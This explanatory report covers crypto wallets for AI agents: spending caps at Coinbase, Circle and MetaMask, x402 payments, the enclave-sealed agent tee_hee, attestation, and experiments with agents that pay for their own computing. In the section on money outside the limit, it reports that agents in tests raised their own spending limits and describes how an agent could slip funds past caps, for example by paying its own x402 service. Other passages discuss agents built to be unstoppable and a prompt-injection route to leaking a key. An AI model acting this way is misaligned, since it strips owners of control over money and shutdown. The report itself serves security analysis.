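If a key in a settings file leaks, the owner has to move the coins to a new address. If Coinbase holds the key, the developer instead has a "wallet secret" that authorizes signing requests, according to Coinbase's *Security*. A thief who copies the secret can also order payments, but the developer can stop this by deleting the secret and generating another, without moving the coins.

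### How an agent pays with x402

All three companies' wallets can pay through x402, a standard for selling things to programs. Lourdesamy's *Coinbase Launches ‘Agentic Wallets’ to Power Autonomous AI Payments* traces the name to 402, "Payment Required", one of the numbered codes that web servers send in reply to requests, such as 404 for a missing page. Code 402 was part of the web's original design but lay dormant until Coinbase released x402 in May 2025, according to Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026).

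Suppose an agent needs a weather forecast from a site that charges two cents. It requests the forecast, and the server responds with code 402, the price and the address to pay. The agent's wallet signs a payment, usually in USDC, and the agent repeats its request with the signed payment attached. The server, or a company it uses for this, checks the payment and has it settled on the blockchain, and the server sends the forecast. The agent doesn't need a card or an account with the seller. If the forecast is wrong, only the seller can refund the money.

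Since the seller names the price, the buyer needs a cap on each payment. A wallet with a five-cent cap pays for the forecast but blocks the payment if the server raises the price to $3.

By Coinbase's count, agents and other programs had made 50 million x402 payments by February 2026. The count doesn't show their total value, and 50 million payments of one cent would come to only $500,000. Bloomberg questioned the scale of agent payments more directly in its March article, *Stablecoin Firms Bet Big on AI Agent Payments That Barely Exist* (2026). The companies have still kept building. In July, Circle opened a marketplace of x402 services whose sellers it screens against sanctions lists, and it now runs its own service for settling the payments.

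### Coinbase's Agentic Wallets

The wallet that Coinbase launched on 11 February 2026 comes in two versions. Developers can install one that agents operate by typing commands, and Coinbase's *Overview* lists sending and trading coins among its uses. The other version connects to assistants such as Claude through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving AI models outside tools, and can only find x402 services and pay for them.

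In both, Coinbase stores the key. Its wallet servers run secure enclaves on machines rented from Amazon, with no permanent storage, no outside network connection and no way for an administrator to log in. A signing request must include proof that the sender has the right credential. For people who log in with an email address, the credential is a temporary secret that their own device generates and stores. The server passes the request through the enclave's only channel. The enclave then checks the credential, decrypts the key, signs and sends back the result, so the agent can complete a payment without handling the key.

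*Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) describes two limits, one on each transaction and one on the total for a session. In the MCP version, the owner sets both in the wallet's own window. Coinbase's *FAQ* gives the examples of $0.05 per payment and $5 per session. A session limit doesn't cap a month's spending unless something also limits the number of sessions. With a $5 limit, an owner who opens ten sessions a day allows the agent to spend up to $50 a day.

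Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet MCP Tools* lists three things that agents using this version cannot do: change the limits, add money, or send coins to an address of their choice. Within the limits, however, they may buy from any seller whose payments Coinbase doesn't block. Anyone can set up an x402 service, and Coinbase invites people to do so, so a swindler can still sell an agent a worthless file instead of asking for a transfer.

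Coinbase checks the limits before any transaction. It also checks the recipient against the sanctions list of OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, and screens for other payments it considers high-risk. If a transfer fails the sanctions check, Coinbase doesn't submit it to the blockchain, even if the owner approves it. The owner can pay from this address without Coinbase only if they have a copy of the key.

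The owner also depends on an email provider, because they log in with an emailed code. Coinbase advises anyone who loses their email account to work with the provider to recover it. Until they regain access, they may be unable to use the wallet's money.

### One payment from a Circle wallet

Circle launched its agent wallets on 11 May 2026 with a default cap of 100 USDC a month. Suppose someone puts 50,000 USDC into one, all on a single blockchain, and leaves the cap unchanged. The agent then tries to pay a data supplier 30 USDC.

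The owner has already logged in with an emailed code. The agent enters a transfer command in Circle's software, giving the supplier's address and the amount, and the software sends the request to Circle, which does not distinguish between requests from the owner and the agent. The 30 USDC payment passes if the agent has sent 50 USDC so far that month, but Circle rejects it if the agent has sent 80, because the total of 110 would exceed the monthly limit. Circle also blocks the transfer if it involves a sanctioned party. A payment that fails either check never reaches the blockchain. If it passes both, Circle's servers sign it using two shares of the private key.

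The servers can sign without putting the shares together. The simplest way to see how this can work is with the kind of signature that Solana uses. Leaving out some details, a signature there contains a number

s = r + e × k

where k is the private key, r is a random number used once, and e is a number that anyone can calculate from the payment and some public values. Let one server hold a share a and the other a share b, with a + b = k. The servers choose random numbers r₁ and r₂, and each works out its own part:

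s₁ = r₁ + e × a

s₂ = r₂ + e × b

The two parts add up to (r₁ + r₂) + e × (a + b), which is a valid signature for the whole key. For example, let a be 7, b be 5, e be 3, r₁ be 10 and r₂ be 4. The first server sends 31 and the second sends 19, for a sum of 50. The undivided key, 12, gives the same result, since 14 + 3 × 12 = 50. The random numbers r₁ and r₂ prevent anyone who sees the parts from working out the shares. Real software uses numbers about 77 digits long and keeps only remainders after division by a fixed number. Ethereum's signature formula also multiplies secret numbers together, so two-share signing there works on the same principle but takes more steps.

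A thief who breaks into one of the servers gets a key share that is useless alone. Circle runs both servers, so the split doesn't limit Circle itself, though it would if someone else ran one of them. Circle says it can't spend the money because the shares work only with the owner's secret credential.

In a different Circle product, where a developer's business controls the wallets, the developer can run one of the two servers and hold one share of the key. Before using that share, a program on the developer's server sends the details of each transaction to the developer's checking software, which can apply any rule the developer chooses. Either Circle or the developer can refuse to contribute its share. Circle runs both servers for the agent wallets, so the owner has to rely on Circle to apply the limit correctly.

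At 100 USDC a month, the agent in the example would take 500 months, or almost 42 years, to empty the wallet. If it also earned 100 USDC a month from customers, the wallet would never run out. However, Circle applies this default cap separately to each blockchain for which the owner has set no limit. If the same agent held 10,000 USDC on each of five blockchains, it could spend 500 USDC a month and empty the wallet in 100 months.

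Owners can set one limit for all the Ethereum-compatible blockchains, choosing maximum amounts per payment, day, week and month. Circle emails them a code to confirm any change to the limit. Owners can also list the addresses the agent may pay and the contracts it may use.

These caps apply only to USDC and EURC, Circle's euro token, though the wallet can also hold ether and many other tokens. If Lobstar Wilde had kept its memecoins in a wallet like this, giving away 52 million of them would not have counted toward its monthly allowance.

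Another gap comes from token approvals, which let a contract withdraw coins from a wallet later. If an agent approves a trading contract in March to withdraw up to 100 USDC, Circle counts the full 100 toward March's limit, even if the contract takes nothing that month. If the owner then cuts the monthly limit to 10, the contract can still withdraw all 100 in June, because the approval is on the blockchain and the withdrawal doesn't go through Circle.

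Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use* (2026) also doesn't guarantee that the limits will always hold. Software errors or simultaneous requests may let through a payment that exceeds them. If the amount of a payment isn't known when the agent authorizes it, Circle may only notify the owner afterward. The owner is responsible for everything done by the agent and any agents it creates. Circle limits its liability to $250.

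### When Circle refuses

When it announced the wallets, Circle (2026) called them "permissionless" and said agents could sign up and start using them immediately. Its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, described AI agents as the customers. But the terms of use, dated the same day, allow an agent to use the service only after a natural person has accepted the terms and taken responsibility for the agent. They also let Circle reject or delay any request at its discretion and close the account at any time, for any reason and without notice.

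Under the terms, Circle cannot start a payment from the wallet or reverse a completed one, and its screening does not let it seize the coins. If it closed the account of the owner with 50,000 USDC, the money would remain at its address on the blockchain, but the owner might have no way to send it anywhere. Circle says people who forget their PIN can recover access by answering security questions, but this only gets them back into a Circle account. They would need the key itself to pay without the company.

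Circle also issues USDC and can freeze it at any address, including those of wallets it doesn't provide. The owner of a Circle wallet that held only ether would avoid such a freeze but would still depend on Circle's servers to sign transactions.

### MetaMask's Guard and Beast modes

MetaMask opened its agent wallet to about 200 traders and developers on 8 June 2026 and to everyone on 6 August, according to Evercode Lab's *MetaMask Agent Wallet*. Owners first choose where to keep the private key. In the standard version, MetaMask keeps it in an enclave on a server. MetaMask's *Architecture* also describes a version for people who bring their own wallet. They give the software on their computer a recovery phrase, a list of words from which it can calculate the key. Those owners control the key locally, but they keep the secret on the same machine as the agent, much as users of the free toolkits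 do.

MetaMask offers two modes for wallets on its servers. Guard Mode checks each payment against lists of approved networks, addresses and token recipients, and against a limit on the total value that leaves the wallet in 24 hours. If a payment fails a check, the software holds it for the owner to approve or reject by email or in MetaMask's phone app. MetaMask's *Trading modes* recommends Guard Mode for most people. Beast Mode has no such lists or limit. It holds only transactions that look malicious or risky, so an agent could send the whole balance to an unknown address that doesn't look suspicious without anyone's approval.

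Switching from Guard to Beast requires the owner's approval, while switching back takes effect at once. This is sensible because waiting to remove a limit does little harm, but the owner could lose the whole balance while waiting to restore one.

MetaMask's limit applies to the previous 24 hours at any given moment. If an agent allowed $100 a day spends $100 at 11:59 p.m., another $100 payment two minutes later needs approval, whereas a cap that reset at midnight would allow it. MetaMask simulates each transaction to see what will leave the wallet, and counts the value in dollars. In an example from its *Outflow policy*, an agent swaps 10 USDC for ether and then the ether for another stablecoin, which counts as $20 although the owner still has about $10. An agent that trades often can therefore reach the limit without spending anything, which may lead some owners to choose Beast Mode.

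Counting in dollars would have suited Lobstar Wilde better than Circle's method, provided the simulation could price its memecoin. But MetaMask concedes that it can't reliably track transactions it can't simulate. MetaMask also doesn't count some signed permissions, which authorize someone else to withdraw tokens later. In those cases, owners have to rely on their lists of approved addresses.

Software from the security company Blockaid scans MetaMask payments for signs of fraud before they go out. A sanctions check, by contrast, looks for the payee on a government's list and may not protect the owner from an ordinary thief. MetaMask writes that it automatically rejects malicious transactions and asks the owner about others that it flags, but its comparison of the wallet's two modes lists malicious transactions among those the owner can approve. If the comparison is correct, the owner can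 override the fraud scan, whereas a Coinbase or Circle customer can't override a failed sanctions check.

MetaMask also offers to cover losses of up to $10,000 a month on eligible transactions that its scan had marked as safe, subject to subscription terms. The scan would probably not flag a payment that is merely foolish, such as a tip a thousand times too large.

If MetaMask's service stopped signing altogether, an owner would need the recovery phrase. Evercode Lab, which builds wallets for businesses, writes that owners can export the phrase at any time. But according to a preview version of MetaMask's documentation, they can export it only "when supported by your account configuration".

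### Whose custody it is

MetaMask calls its wallet "fully self-custodial", Reppel and Nickerson claim "true self-custody" for Coinbase's, and Circle writes that the user retains custody. All three companies mean that the person who logs in, not the agent, is supposed to be in control, and the agent acts with that person's permission.

With these agent wallets, the company says it cannot make a payment unless the owner's credential authorizes it, whereas an exchange can move the coins in a customer's account by itself. If the enclaves and split keys work as described, this protects against a dishonest employee. Coinbase also lets agents use exchange accounts. In June 2026 it launched Coinbase for Agents, which it says connects an agent directly to its owner's ordinary exchange account. The owner can let the agent trade from the main balance or restrict it to a separate portfolio, where it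 cannot see the rest of the account.

Still, the owner of a wallet on one of these companies' servers does not have the sole control that the SEC bulletin's definition requires. The owner has to authorize a payment and the company has to let its servers sign it, so either can stop it. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet* uses the plainer and more accurate description "a Coinbase-managed wallet".

The company's servers apply the limit, so the agent can't avoid it by editing a file on its own computer. An owner who exports the key no longer depends on the company, but the exported key works without the company's limits. Owners who want the option of leaving the company would do best to keep the exported key somewhere the agent has never had access to.

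That dependence helps an owner who is worried about a runaway or hijacked agent, because the company can refuse to sign its transactions. But if the owner is more worried that the company will close their account, perhaps by mistake, they would be safer with a smart contract such as Safe's, where no provider has to sign.

### Money outside the limit

A spending limit that only the owner should be able to change is of little use if the agent can change it too. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) report in *I-HITL* that agents sometimes raised their own spending limit in tests.

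Even a limit that stays in place covers only payments that go through the company. Circle's software lets people import a wallet they made elsewhere, but Circle doesn't store or manage that wallet's key. Stablecoin Insider's *How to revoke AI agent USDC access* warns that such wallets bypass Circle's spending limits and sanctions screening. An owner may use the same program and commands for an imported wallet and a Circle wallet, but the limit of 100 USDC a month applies only to the Circle wallet.

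The same holds for a wallet that an agent makes with ElizaOS or its own code. The agent can fill it from the Circle wallet with transfers that stay within the cap, and the screen should let them through unless the address is on a sanctions list. Even if Circle then closes the account, the Circle wallet's limits don't apply to money that has already left it.

The MCP version of Coinbase's wallet can't make plain transfers like these. But an agent that sells a service through x402 could in principle buy that service from itself, moving money from the limited wallet into another. To notice this, the owner would have to check who was being paid as well as the amounts.

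Cutting off an agent also takes more than logging out of Circle's software once. Logging out affects only the computer on which someone does it, so Stablecoin Insider tells owners to repeat it on every machine that ran the program. Owners also have to cancel any token approvals and empty every address whose key the agent has ever had.

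## Agents whose keys are sealed in hardware

The enclaves at Coinbase and MetaMask sign payments for an owner, who can log in and take control. In October 2024, Nous Research and Teleport, a project of the Ethereum research company Flashbots, used the same kind of hardware to shut the owner out. They put an agent called tee_hee inside an enclave and generated its passwords and private key there. The agent had an X account and an Ethereum address, and for a week no person was supposed to be able to use either.

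People had wondered whether a human was secretly controlling Truth Terminal, and the builders wanted to rule this out for their own agent. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after the chess machine with a man hidden inside. The builders arranged never to learn the agent's passwords, because anyone who had seen them could promise not to interfere but couldn't prove they had forgotten them.

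### Handing an account to a program

The wallet was the easy part, because the program only had to generate the key inside the enclave and never send it out.

The X account was harder, because a person had opened it and knew the password. The program first asked the builders for the login to an email account, checked that the email account had no recovery options, and changed its password to one it had just generated. It then logged in to X through its own browser and changed that password too. It switched the X account to the new email address and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions. If a builder had later asked X for a password reset, the message would have gone to a mailbox that only the program could open. X could still have suspended the account, but no company could do the same to the wallet.

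### How outsiders can check what is running

People outside the enclave can't see inside it, so they rely on an attestation, the hardware's signed statement of which program is running. To produce one, the machine first loads the program and measures it, which means calculating its hash. The hash is a fixed-length number that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the program.

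In tee_hee's Intel processor, one of the registers for these measurements started at zero. Each time the system recorded a new component, the register's value changed to

new value = H(old value, x)

where H is the hash function and x is the component's own hash. Software can add to this register but can't set it to a chosen value, so the final number depends on every component and on their order. For tee_hee the register recorded three: the operating system's files, the agent's configuration file and a certificate. Phala's *Truth of AI Agent*, from the company whose software ran the enclave, lists the three hashes and gives a short program that repeats the calculation. The result matches the number in the attestation.

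The program runs and creates its secrets only after it has been loaded. The hardware then signs a document, called an attestation, that contains the measurements, the machine's configuration details and a short field that the program fills in. A chain of signatures links the attestation to Intel's public key. The program requested its attestation right after changing the passwords and wrote the name of the X account in the field. Because the published code reaches this step only after taking over the account, an attestation containing that name is evidence that the takeover had happened. An agent can put its wallet's public key in the same field, so that anyone can tell which payments the sealed program signed.

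An outsider checks the signatures, calculates the measurements of the published program and compares them with those in the attestation. If they match, the outsider still has to read the code to learn what the program does.

This comparison had gaps for tee_hee. Phala conceded that its operating system image was not yet fully reproducible, so someone who built it from the source code might not get an identical file. People could inspect the file that had run but couldn't be sure it came from the published source. The configuration file also contained secrets, so the builders could not release it. Phala instead used a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the data behind it, to show that the file had the right hash and named the right program. The file's other settings stayed hidden.

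The builders also didn't publish the code until 7:19 p.m. Pacific time on 29 October, three hours after announcing the agent. Before then, no one else could check their claims against the code.

### After seven days

Seven days after launch, a timer would make the program print the account's credentials in a log that the administrator could read, so that people could recover the account or hand it to another program. Until then, Nous Research wrote, the builders could interfere only by shutting down the one machine that ran the program.

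On that schedule, the proof of independence expired on 5 November 2024. Any later post could have come from a person who had read the log. There seems to be no public record of whether anyone took the account back, though Ecosyste.ms (2024), a directory of open-source software, shows a change to the project's code on 7 November. The builders' description of the timer mentions account credentials but not the wallet's key. If the log left out the key, access to any ether at the address depended on that machine staying on.

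### What a genuine attestation leaves open

An attestation identifies the program that is running, but that program may still behave badly. Allen and colleagues describe trusted computers as meant to guarantee that a correctly constructed program does what it is told. If Freysa's model had been running in an enclave, its attestation would still have been valid on the day it gave away the prize pool. An enclave also would not have prevented the crash that erased Lobstar Wilde's record of its holdings.

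A developer can use attestation to prove the narrower claim that an agent's answer went through a safety check. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a published program that runs the developer's secret agent inside the enclave and passes everything the agent receives and sends through the check. Each answer comes with a fresh attestation that includes a hash of the question and the answer, so the user can confirm that the check ran on that answer without seeing the agent's code. The attestation doesn't show whether the check is good enough to catch a fraudulent invoice.

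Allen and colleagues note that a trusted computer can prove that a program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is correct. Similarly, a sealed agent that trades on a price from a website can lose money if the price is false, even though its attestation remains valid.

The language model behind tee_hee also ran outside the enclave. The enclave held the agent's memory, its accounts and the loop that ran it, but the model's replies came through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to language models. The builders acknowledged that they relied on OpenRouter to do this faithfully. Anyone able to alter the replies could have decided what tee_hee posted without knowing a password. The attestation was good evidence that no person could log in as tee_hee, but it did less to rule out someone steering it. If an agent's model orders payments, anyone who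 can alter the replies can also spend its money. *VET Your Agent* (2025) concludes that enclaves are not sufficient for agents that reach their model through an outside company's servers.

Running the model inside the enclave would close this gap. Oasis' *Runtime Off-Chain Logic (ROFL)* gives developers an example chatbot built this way. However, a model small enough to run on a rented machine may be less capable than one from a leading lab.

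Phala overstated what attestation could prove about TEE, a memecoin that somebody created within ninety minutes of tee_hee's launch and that reached a listed value of $45 million. ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* reports that the agent's first post had given out its wallet address, which may have encouraged buyers to see a connection between the agent and the token. Phala wrote that the attestation made it easy to verify that there was none. The attestation could help show that the sealed program had not created the token, but not who had, because anyone can launch a token from an ordinary wallet. To judge whether the builders were involved, buyers had only the builders' statement that the experiment had no affiliation with any token.

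### ElizaOS agents on Oasis

Oasis, a blockchain network with enclaves on many of its computers, lets developers run ElizaOS agents with keys sealed in an enclave instead of stored in a settings file. It calls these agents "trustless", meaning that users don't have to trust the person who runs them.

According to Oasis' guide *Trustless AI Agent*, the developer packs the agent and its database into a container, registers it on the Oasis blockchain with the measurements of the approved program, and rents a machine to run it. On the test network, the first rental lasts an hour, and the developer can pay to extend it. The network's key managers, which also run in enclaves, derive the agent's keys from a master secret. If one machine fails, the agent can start on another and obtain the same key. tee_hee's design did not provide for this.

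The guide's example uses an OpenAI model outside the enclave and sets no spending limit. The guide also warns developers not to print secrets in the agent's logs, because the administrator can read the logs and the host's machine stores them unencrypted.

Sample code in an earlier draft of Oasis's guide shows how a key could escape from a working enclave. The code gives the private key to the agent's software and instructs the model never to expose it. An enclave stops outsiders from reading its memory, but the program inside can send data wherever its code allows. If such an agent has a tool for running commands, an attacker who persuades it to use the tool might get the key in an ordinary message. The builders of tee_hee avoided this by writing code that never passed the key to an outside service. Checking whether a key is sealed therefore requires examining the program for ways the key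 could leave, as well as verifying the chip's signature.

The guide explains how to register the finished agent under ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard for public lists of agents. Alchemy's *ERC-8004*, a page from a company that sells blockchain services, notes that the standard's developers withdrew one of these lists for rework and that the official deployment omits it. That list was for validations, such as proof that an agent ran in an enclave. A customer who wants an agent validated has to use a particular provider.

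### Who can still interfere

Whoever owns the machine an agent runs on can switch the machine off. Oasis has a pool of hosts, so an agent that one host refuses to run may not be stopped for long if somebody pays another host. An agent that paid its hosts itself would be harder to stop.

The host can also attack an enclave physically. A Flashbots newsletter describes 2025 research, known as TEE.fail, that used physical access and inexpensive equipment to compromise modern enclaves from both Intel and AMD. This disproved Phala's 2024 claim that even hackers with physical access to the hardware could not tamper with the agent. The newsletter also links to a Flashbots article arguing that the attack does not affect the company's own products. That may be right for machines in a guarded data centre, but an agent on a stranger's computer is exposed because the stranger has physical access. Repairing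 the chip afterwards does not protect the wallet if someone has already copied its key.

Anyone who relies on an attestation also relies on the chip maker. If someone stole Intel's signing keys, or Intel misused them, a false attestation would look genuine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which uses enclaves for a different purpose, explains that the strength of the evidence depends on trust in the vendor's attestation system and on how current the list of approved measurements is.

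Many sealed programs also need updates, if only to repair faults, and someone has to approve them. *Upgrade governance*, by Lit Protocol, a company that manages keys in enclaves, distinguishes what code is running from who decides which code may run. The company's key management system releases keys only to versions on an approved list. Several people must sign a blockchain transaction to add a version to the list, and someone must then install that version in a separate step, so no employee can do both alone.

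On Oasis, each app has a list of permitted enclave programs, which the app's administrator can change. The administrator could apparently take the agent's coins without seeing the key, by approving a new version that sends them to an address the administrator chooses. Oasis keeps a public history of updates, so others could find out, though perhaps only after the payment. The administrator could rule this out only by giving up the power to update or sharing it with people who would refuse such an update.

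Backups create another group with power. In Oasis' *ADR 0023* (2025), a technical proposal, the network's developers acknowledge that an attacker who compromised a single key manager enclave could learn past secrets. They propose giving each key manager only a share. A straight line shows the idea, although the real scheme uses more complicated curves. Let the secret be 7, and take the line

y = 7 + 3x

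The first manager gets the line's height at x = 1, which is 10, the second gets 13 and the third gets 16. Any two of them can draw the line and read the secret, 7, from its height at x = 0, but one alone learns nothing useful. Periodically, the managers add a new line that passes through zero, such as y = 5x, which changes their shares to 15, 23 and 31 but leaves the secret at 7. A thief who stole the 10 last month and steals the 23 today gets the wrong answer, −3. With such a scheme, an attacker has to break into several enclaves in the same period, but enough managers acting together can still rebuild the key.

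Fairblock's *Unruggable AI*, a software demonstration, backs up the key of an agent that runs on a single machine. The enclave regularly sends an encrypted copy of its private key to a smart contract. If the copies stop arriving, the contract lets one named address recover the key. This saves the coins if the machine breaks down, but a host who also controls the named address can get the key by switching the machine off and waiting.

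### Limits fixed before sealing

Developers can give a sealed agent a spending limit by writing the limit into the program before the hardware measures it. The limit has to be in ordinary code that sits between the model and the key. *Agentic Asset Execution Layer for PRECOP* (2026) follows this pattern for Bitcoin. The model builds transactions without touching the key, and a checker in the enclave treats them as untrusted and can enforce spending rules before they are signed.

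Anyone can read a sealed limit in the published code and use the attestation to confirm that it applies, whereas Circle's customers have to trust the company's servers to enforce its cap of 100 USDC a month. If nobody can update the program, the operator also can't quietly raise the limit.

Nobody can lower a spending cap that is fixed in the sealed program. If the cap is in ether and the price of ether rises fivefold, the agent can spend five times as many dollars a day, and the builders can only switch it off, if they still control the machine. A cap in dollars would avoid this, but whoever supplied the program with the price of ether could loosen the cap by reporting too low a price. If the supplier closed down, the agent would either stop paying or pay without a limit, depending on what its programmers had chosen.

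If an agent were sealed with no spending limit and no way to update its code, nobody could add a limit to it later. Even a court could not make its builders add one or sign a refund, because they would have neither the key nor a way to change the code.

Builders can keep a way to correct mistakes, but a person who can install any new version of the program can install one that takes the money. It would be safer for the sealed program to let named people pause payments or lower the spending cap, but never raise it or choose who gets paid. They could influence the agent a little through what they blocked, but could not spend its coins. Builders can also set a date on which control returns to people, as tee_hee's builders did with the timer.

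The spending limit can also be outside the enclave. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) describes a smart contract that holds the money and approves a payment only if it comes with an attestation or is signed with a listed enclave's key. If the contract also has a cap, its signers can change the cap without touching the sealed program, and a thief who extracts the enclave's key can steal no more than the cap allows. This seems better than a limit inside the enclave for an owner who wants to keep control. It is less attractive to someone who wants proof that no human has a say, because the signers control the cap.

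### Proof of independence and its price

The case for giving up control rests on distrust of the people who run agents. Oasis' *The Future of Crypto x AI* argues that most agents have a treasury controlled by one person or a group, which invites scams and mismanagement. It concludes that agents should control their own money in a way outsiders can verify. The problem is real, and an attestation could have answered at least some of the questions investors in ai16z and GOAT had about who was in charge.

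Ritual, a company that builds blockchain systems for AI, goes further and says a system "is not an agent yet" if it can't keep its own keys and money. By that definition, the programs that pay through Coinbase's and Circle's wallets are not agents, even though they choose and carry out their own actions.

An attestation protects investors from an operator who might take the money, but it does little to protect people the agent might harm. Marino and Juels worry that if an agent runs on a decentralized network like Oasis, there may be no way to identify it or switch it off. They call for research into limits on agents' funding and spending, wallets that need a human signature, and kill switches for the smart contracts that agents create. Allen and colleagues also list unstoppable agents among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but consider it an open question which of these threats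 are realistic.

Few agents would meet the defenders' own standard of proof. Oasis writes that people shouldn't trust an agent unless it is open source, audited and reproducible, runs in an enclave that regularly proves its state on a blockchain, and manages its keys through a decentralized system. tee_hee fell short because its image was not fully reproducible and its key was on one machine. Oasis' *The Agentic Web* nevertheless calls it the first "provably autonomous" agent in an enclave. A speaker from Oasis gave a talk titled "Attestations Alone Aren't Enough" at the 6th edition of Flashbots' TEE.salon, in Buenos Aires on November 18, 2025.

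tee_hee's builders risked little by giving up control, because they did it for a week and could shut the agent down at any time. Strangers sent Truth Terminal $43 million in tokens. If that happened to an agent that had been permanently sealed while its wallet was almost empty, the risk would be much greater, because its only spending rules would be those its builders had thought to write when it had little to spend.

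## Agents that pay for their own computing

Sealing a private key in hardware keeps people from accessing an agent's coins, but somebody owns the hardware and charges rent for it. Unless the agent runs its own language model, it also has to pay to use one. An operator who covers these bills can stop the agent by no longer paying them. If the agent paid them with money it had earned itself, the operator would lose that power, but the companies charging the agent could still refuse to serve it.

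*Self-Sovereign Agent*, a March 2026 paper by Qu, Zhao and colleagues, sets out what an agent that pays for its own computing would need. Among other things, the agent must be able to migrate, and to acquire and spend enough money or computing credit to keep running "without a fixed human sponsor". The paper treats this as a prospect that still faces technical barriers. Two crypto projects, Spore.fun and Automaton, had already tried to build something close to it.

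### How long a balance lasts

An agent's runway is the number of days until its money runs out:

runway = balance ÷ (daily cost − daily income)

An agent with $5,000 that spends $60 a day and earns $20 loses $40 a day, so it can run for 125 days. If it earned $50 a day, it could run for 500 days. If it earned $60 a day, its balance would stop falling and it would not run out of money.

An agent with a large enough balance can pay for its computing without earning anything. In January 2025, Truth Terminal's wallet had a listed value of $43 million. One thousandth of that, if converted to dollars, would cover $60 of computing a day for almost two years.

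A spending limit also affects how long an agent can run. With a cap of $50 a day, the agent above could not pay its $60 daily bill and might stop running with thousands of dollars still in its wallet. A cap of $100 a day would cover the bill and leave $40 a day for other purchases.

### Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and his colleagues at Phala, the company whose software ran tee_hee's enclave, launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024. They called it a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Hu and Rong (2025) studied it in *Spore in the Wild*, collecting 17,214 posts from the first agent, tracing payments on the Solana blockchain and interviewing two of the developers.

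Each agent ran on ElizaOS inside an enclave on Phala's machines. When it started, it launched its own memecoin through Pump.fun, and the money raised was meant to pay its rent to Phala. If its tokens reached a combined listed value of $500,000, it could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If they did not reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent was supposed to destroy itself and leave its remaining money to a common treasury.

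The agents' income came from people speculating on memecoins, and depended on attention. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that speculators bought the tokens of the first two offspring, Adam and Eve, almost at once. Other traders, known as snipers, wiped out a whole generation of agents by watching the public wallets that paid for new launches and buying up the first tokens before ordinary buyers could.

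The developers responded by changing how agents launched their tokens. At first, each agent split its money among seven candidate tokens and kept the one least affected by snipers. A later version abandoned any launch that looked suspicious and published the token's address only when the buying looked natural. Hu and Rong ask whether agents that need this much help from people are evolving "in the wild".

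One paper reports thirteen offspring over four generations, but only the original agent was still running when the paper was written. On 18 May 2025, not quite five months after the launch, that agent had $114,072 in its wallet. At $60 a day, this would last more than five years if the agent could sell what it held at the listed price. The offspring were not necessarily shut down for failing to cover their rent, because the rules also ended any agent whose token stayed below $500,000.

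Phala's developers wrote the rules, its servers ran the agents, and the developers kept a kill switch that could shut down any of them, although Phala advertises the project as evolution "without human intervention". X also had power over the agents. It limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day, requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools, and can suspend bots it considers manipulative. An agent whose income depends on attention could lose that income through these restrictions, even if no one took its private key.

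### Automaton

On 17 February 2026, a developer who posts as Sigil announced "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". Christopher (2026) explains in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that the parts already existed, including agent wallets, x402 payments and software that wakes an agent at regular intervals. Sigil's project, Conway Research, combined them under the rule that an agent stops running if it doesn't earn enough to pay for its computing.

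Conway Research's *Automaton* is free software that anyone can install. On its first run, it generates an Ethereum wallet and signs in to Conway's services with the new key, so it needs no email address or password. A person gives it a name, a first instruction and its creator's address. The documentation doesn't mention storing the key in an enclave, so whoever controls the machine can presumably read it.

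The program then checks its balance regularly. When money gets short, it switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops tasks it can do without. At zero it stops. The agent with $5,000, for example, could cut its costs from $60 to $25 a day once it is down to $1,000. The first $4,000 lasts 100 days. If the agent still earns $20 a day, the last $1,000 lasts another 200. But a cheaper model may also do worse work. If income drops to $5 a day, the last $1,000 lasts only 50 days, for a total of 150, not much better than the 125 days without the cuts.

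People supplied the machines and at least some of the money. Conway Cloud, the service that rents servers to automatons, runs partly on hardware that Sigil bought. The software also includes a command for creators to add funds (the example amount is $5). An automaton that does well can start a copy of itself and put money in the copy's wallet, so later generations could in principle get their first funds from a program.

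Conway Research gives no figures for what automatons earn or how long they last. The closest thing to a record is Tiphis's post *Surviving as an AI Agent*, written in the voice of an agent named Fortune Cat. In it, the agent claims to have paid for its own computing on Conway Cloud in USDC for more than 230 hours, or nearly ten days. This is weak evidence because the only source is the agent or someone posting as one. The agent also could have paid with money already in its wallet, without earning any.

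The software comes with a written constitution, which it also passes on to copies. The constitution requires the agent to earn money only through honest work and to accept death rather than harm anyone. An automaton can rewrite much of its own code but not this file. Protecting the file does not guarantee that the model will follow it. The same documentation describes an agent that is almost out of money as "seeking any path to revenue", and at that point the agent would have the least to lose and be under the most pressure to break the rules.

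Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected that agents like this lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI, and argued that Ethereum should be providing guardrails instead. Nader Dabit, who works with crypto developers, defended the project as the sort of odd experiment that has often moved the field forward. Christopher partly agrees with both and wants more such experiments in controlled settings.

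### What agents have earned

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment by researchers in Japan. They deployed six agents built on OpenClaw, the framework behind Lobstar Wilde, and gave them no task except to keep themselves going. The starting balance was $600, and each call to a language model reduced it.

None of the six agents earned enough to keep running before the money ran out. From 9 May 2026 the researchers funded them with an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one agent, sami, had put together and published. This was the first money any of the agents had earned outside a task the researchers had set, and it would cover eight hours at $15 a day.

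The agents gained more from cutting costs. Early in the experiment, a timer woke sami every five minutes, and dozens of overnight wake-ups at a few cents each used up most of its daily budget. The researchers fixed this by lengthening the interval.

Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents and the internet for the poor earnings. Sign-up forms, phone checks and puzzles designed to keep out bots are made for human users, so people had to create accounts for the agents. Websites blocked several of the agents' attempts to make money, and one critic dismissed their posts as "slop". The researchers also found that a model that solves an assigned problem well is much worse at finding a problem whose solution would earn enough to cover its costs.

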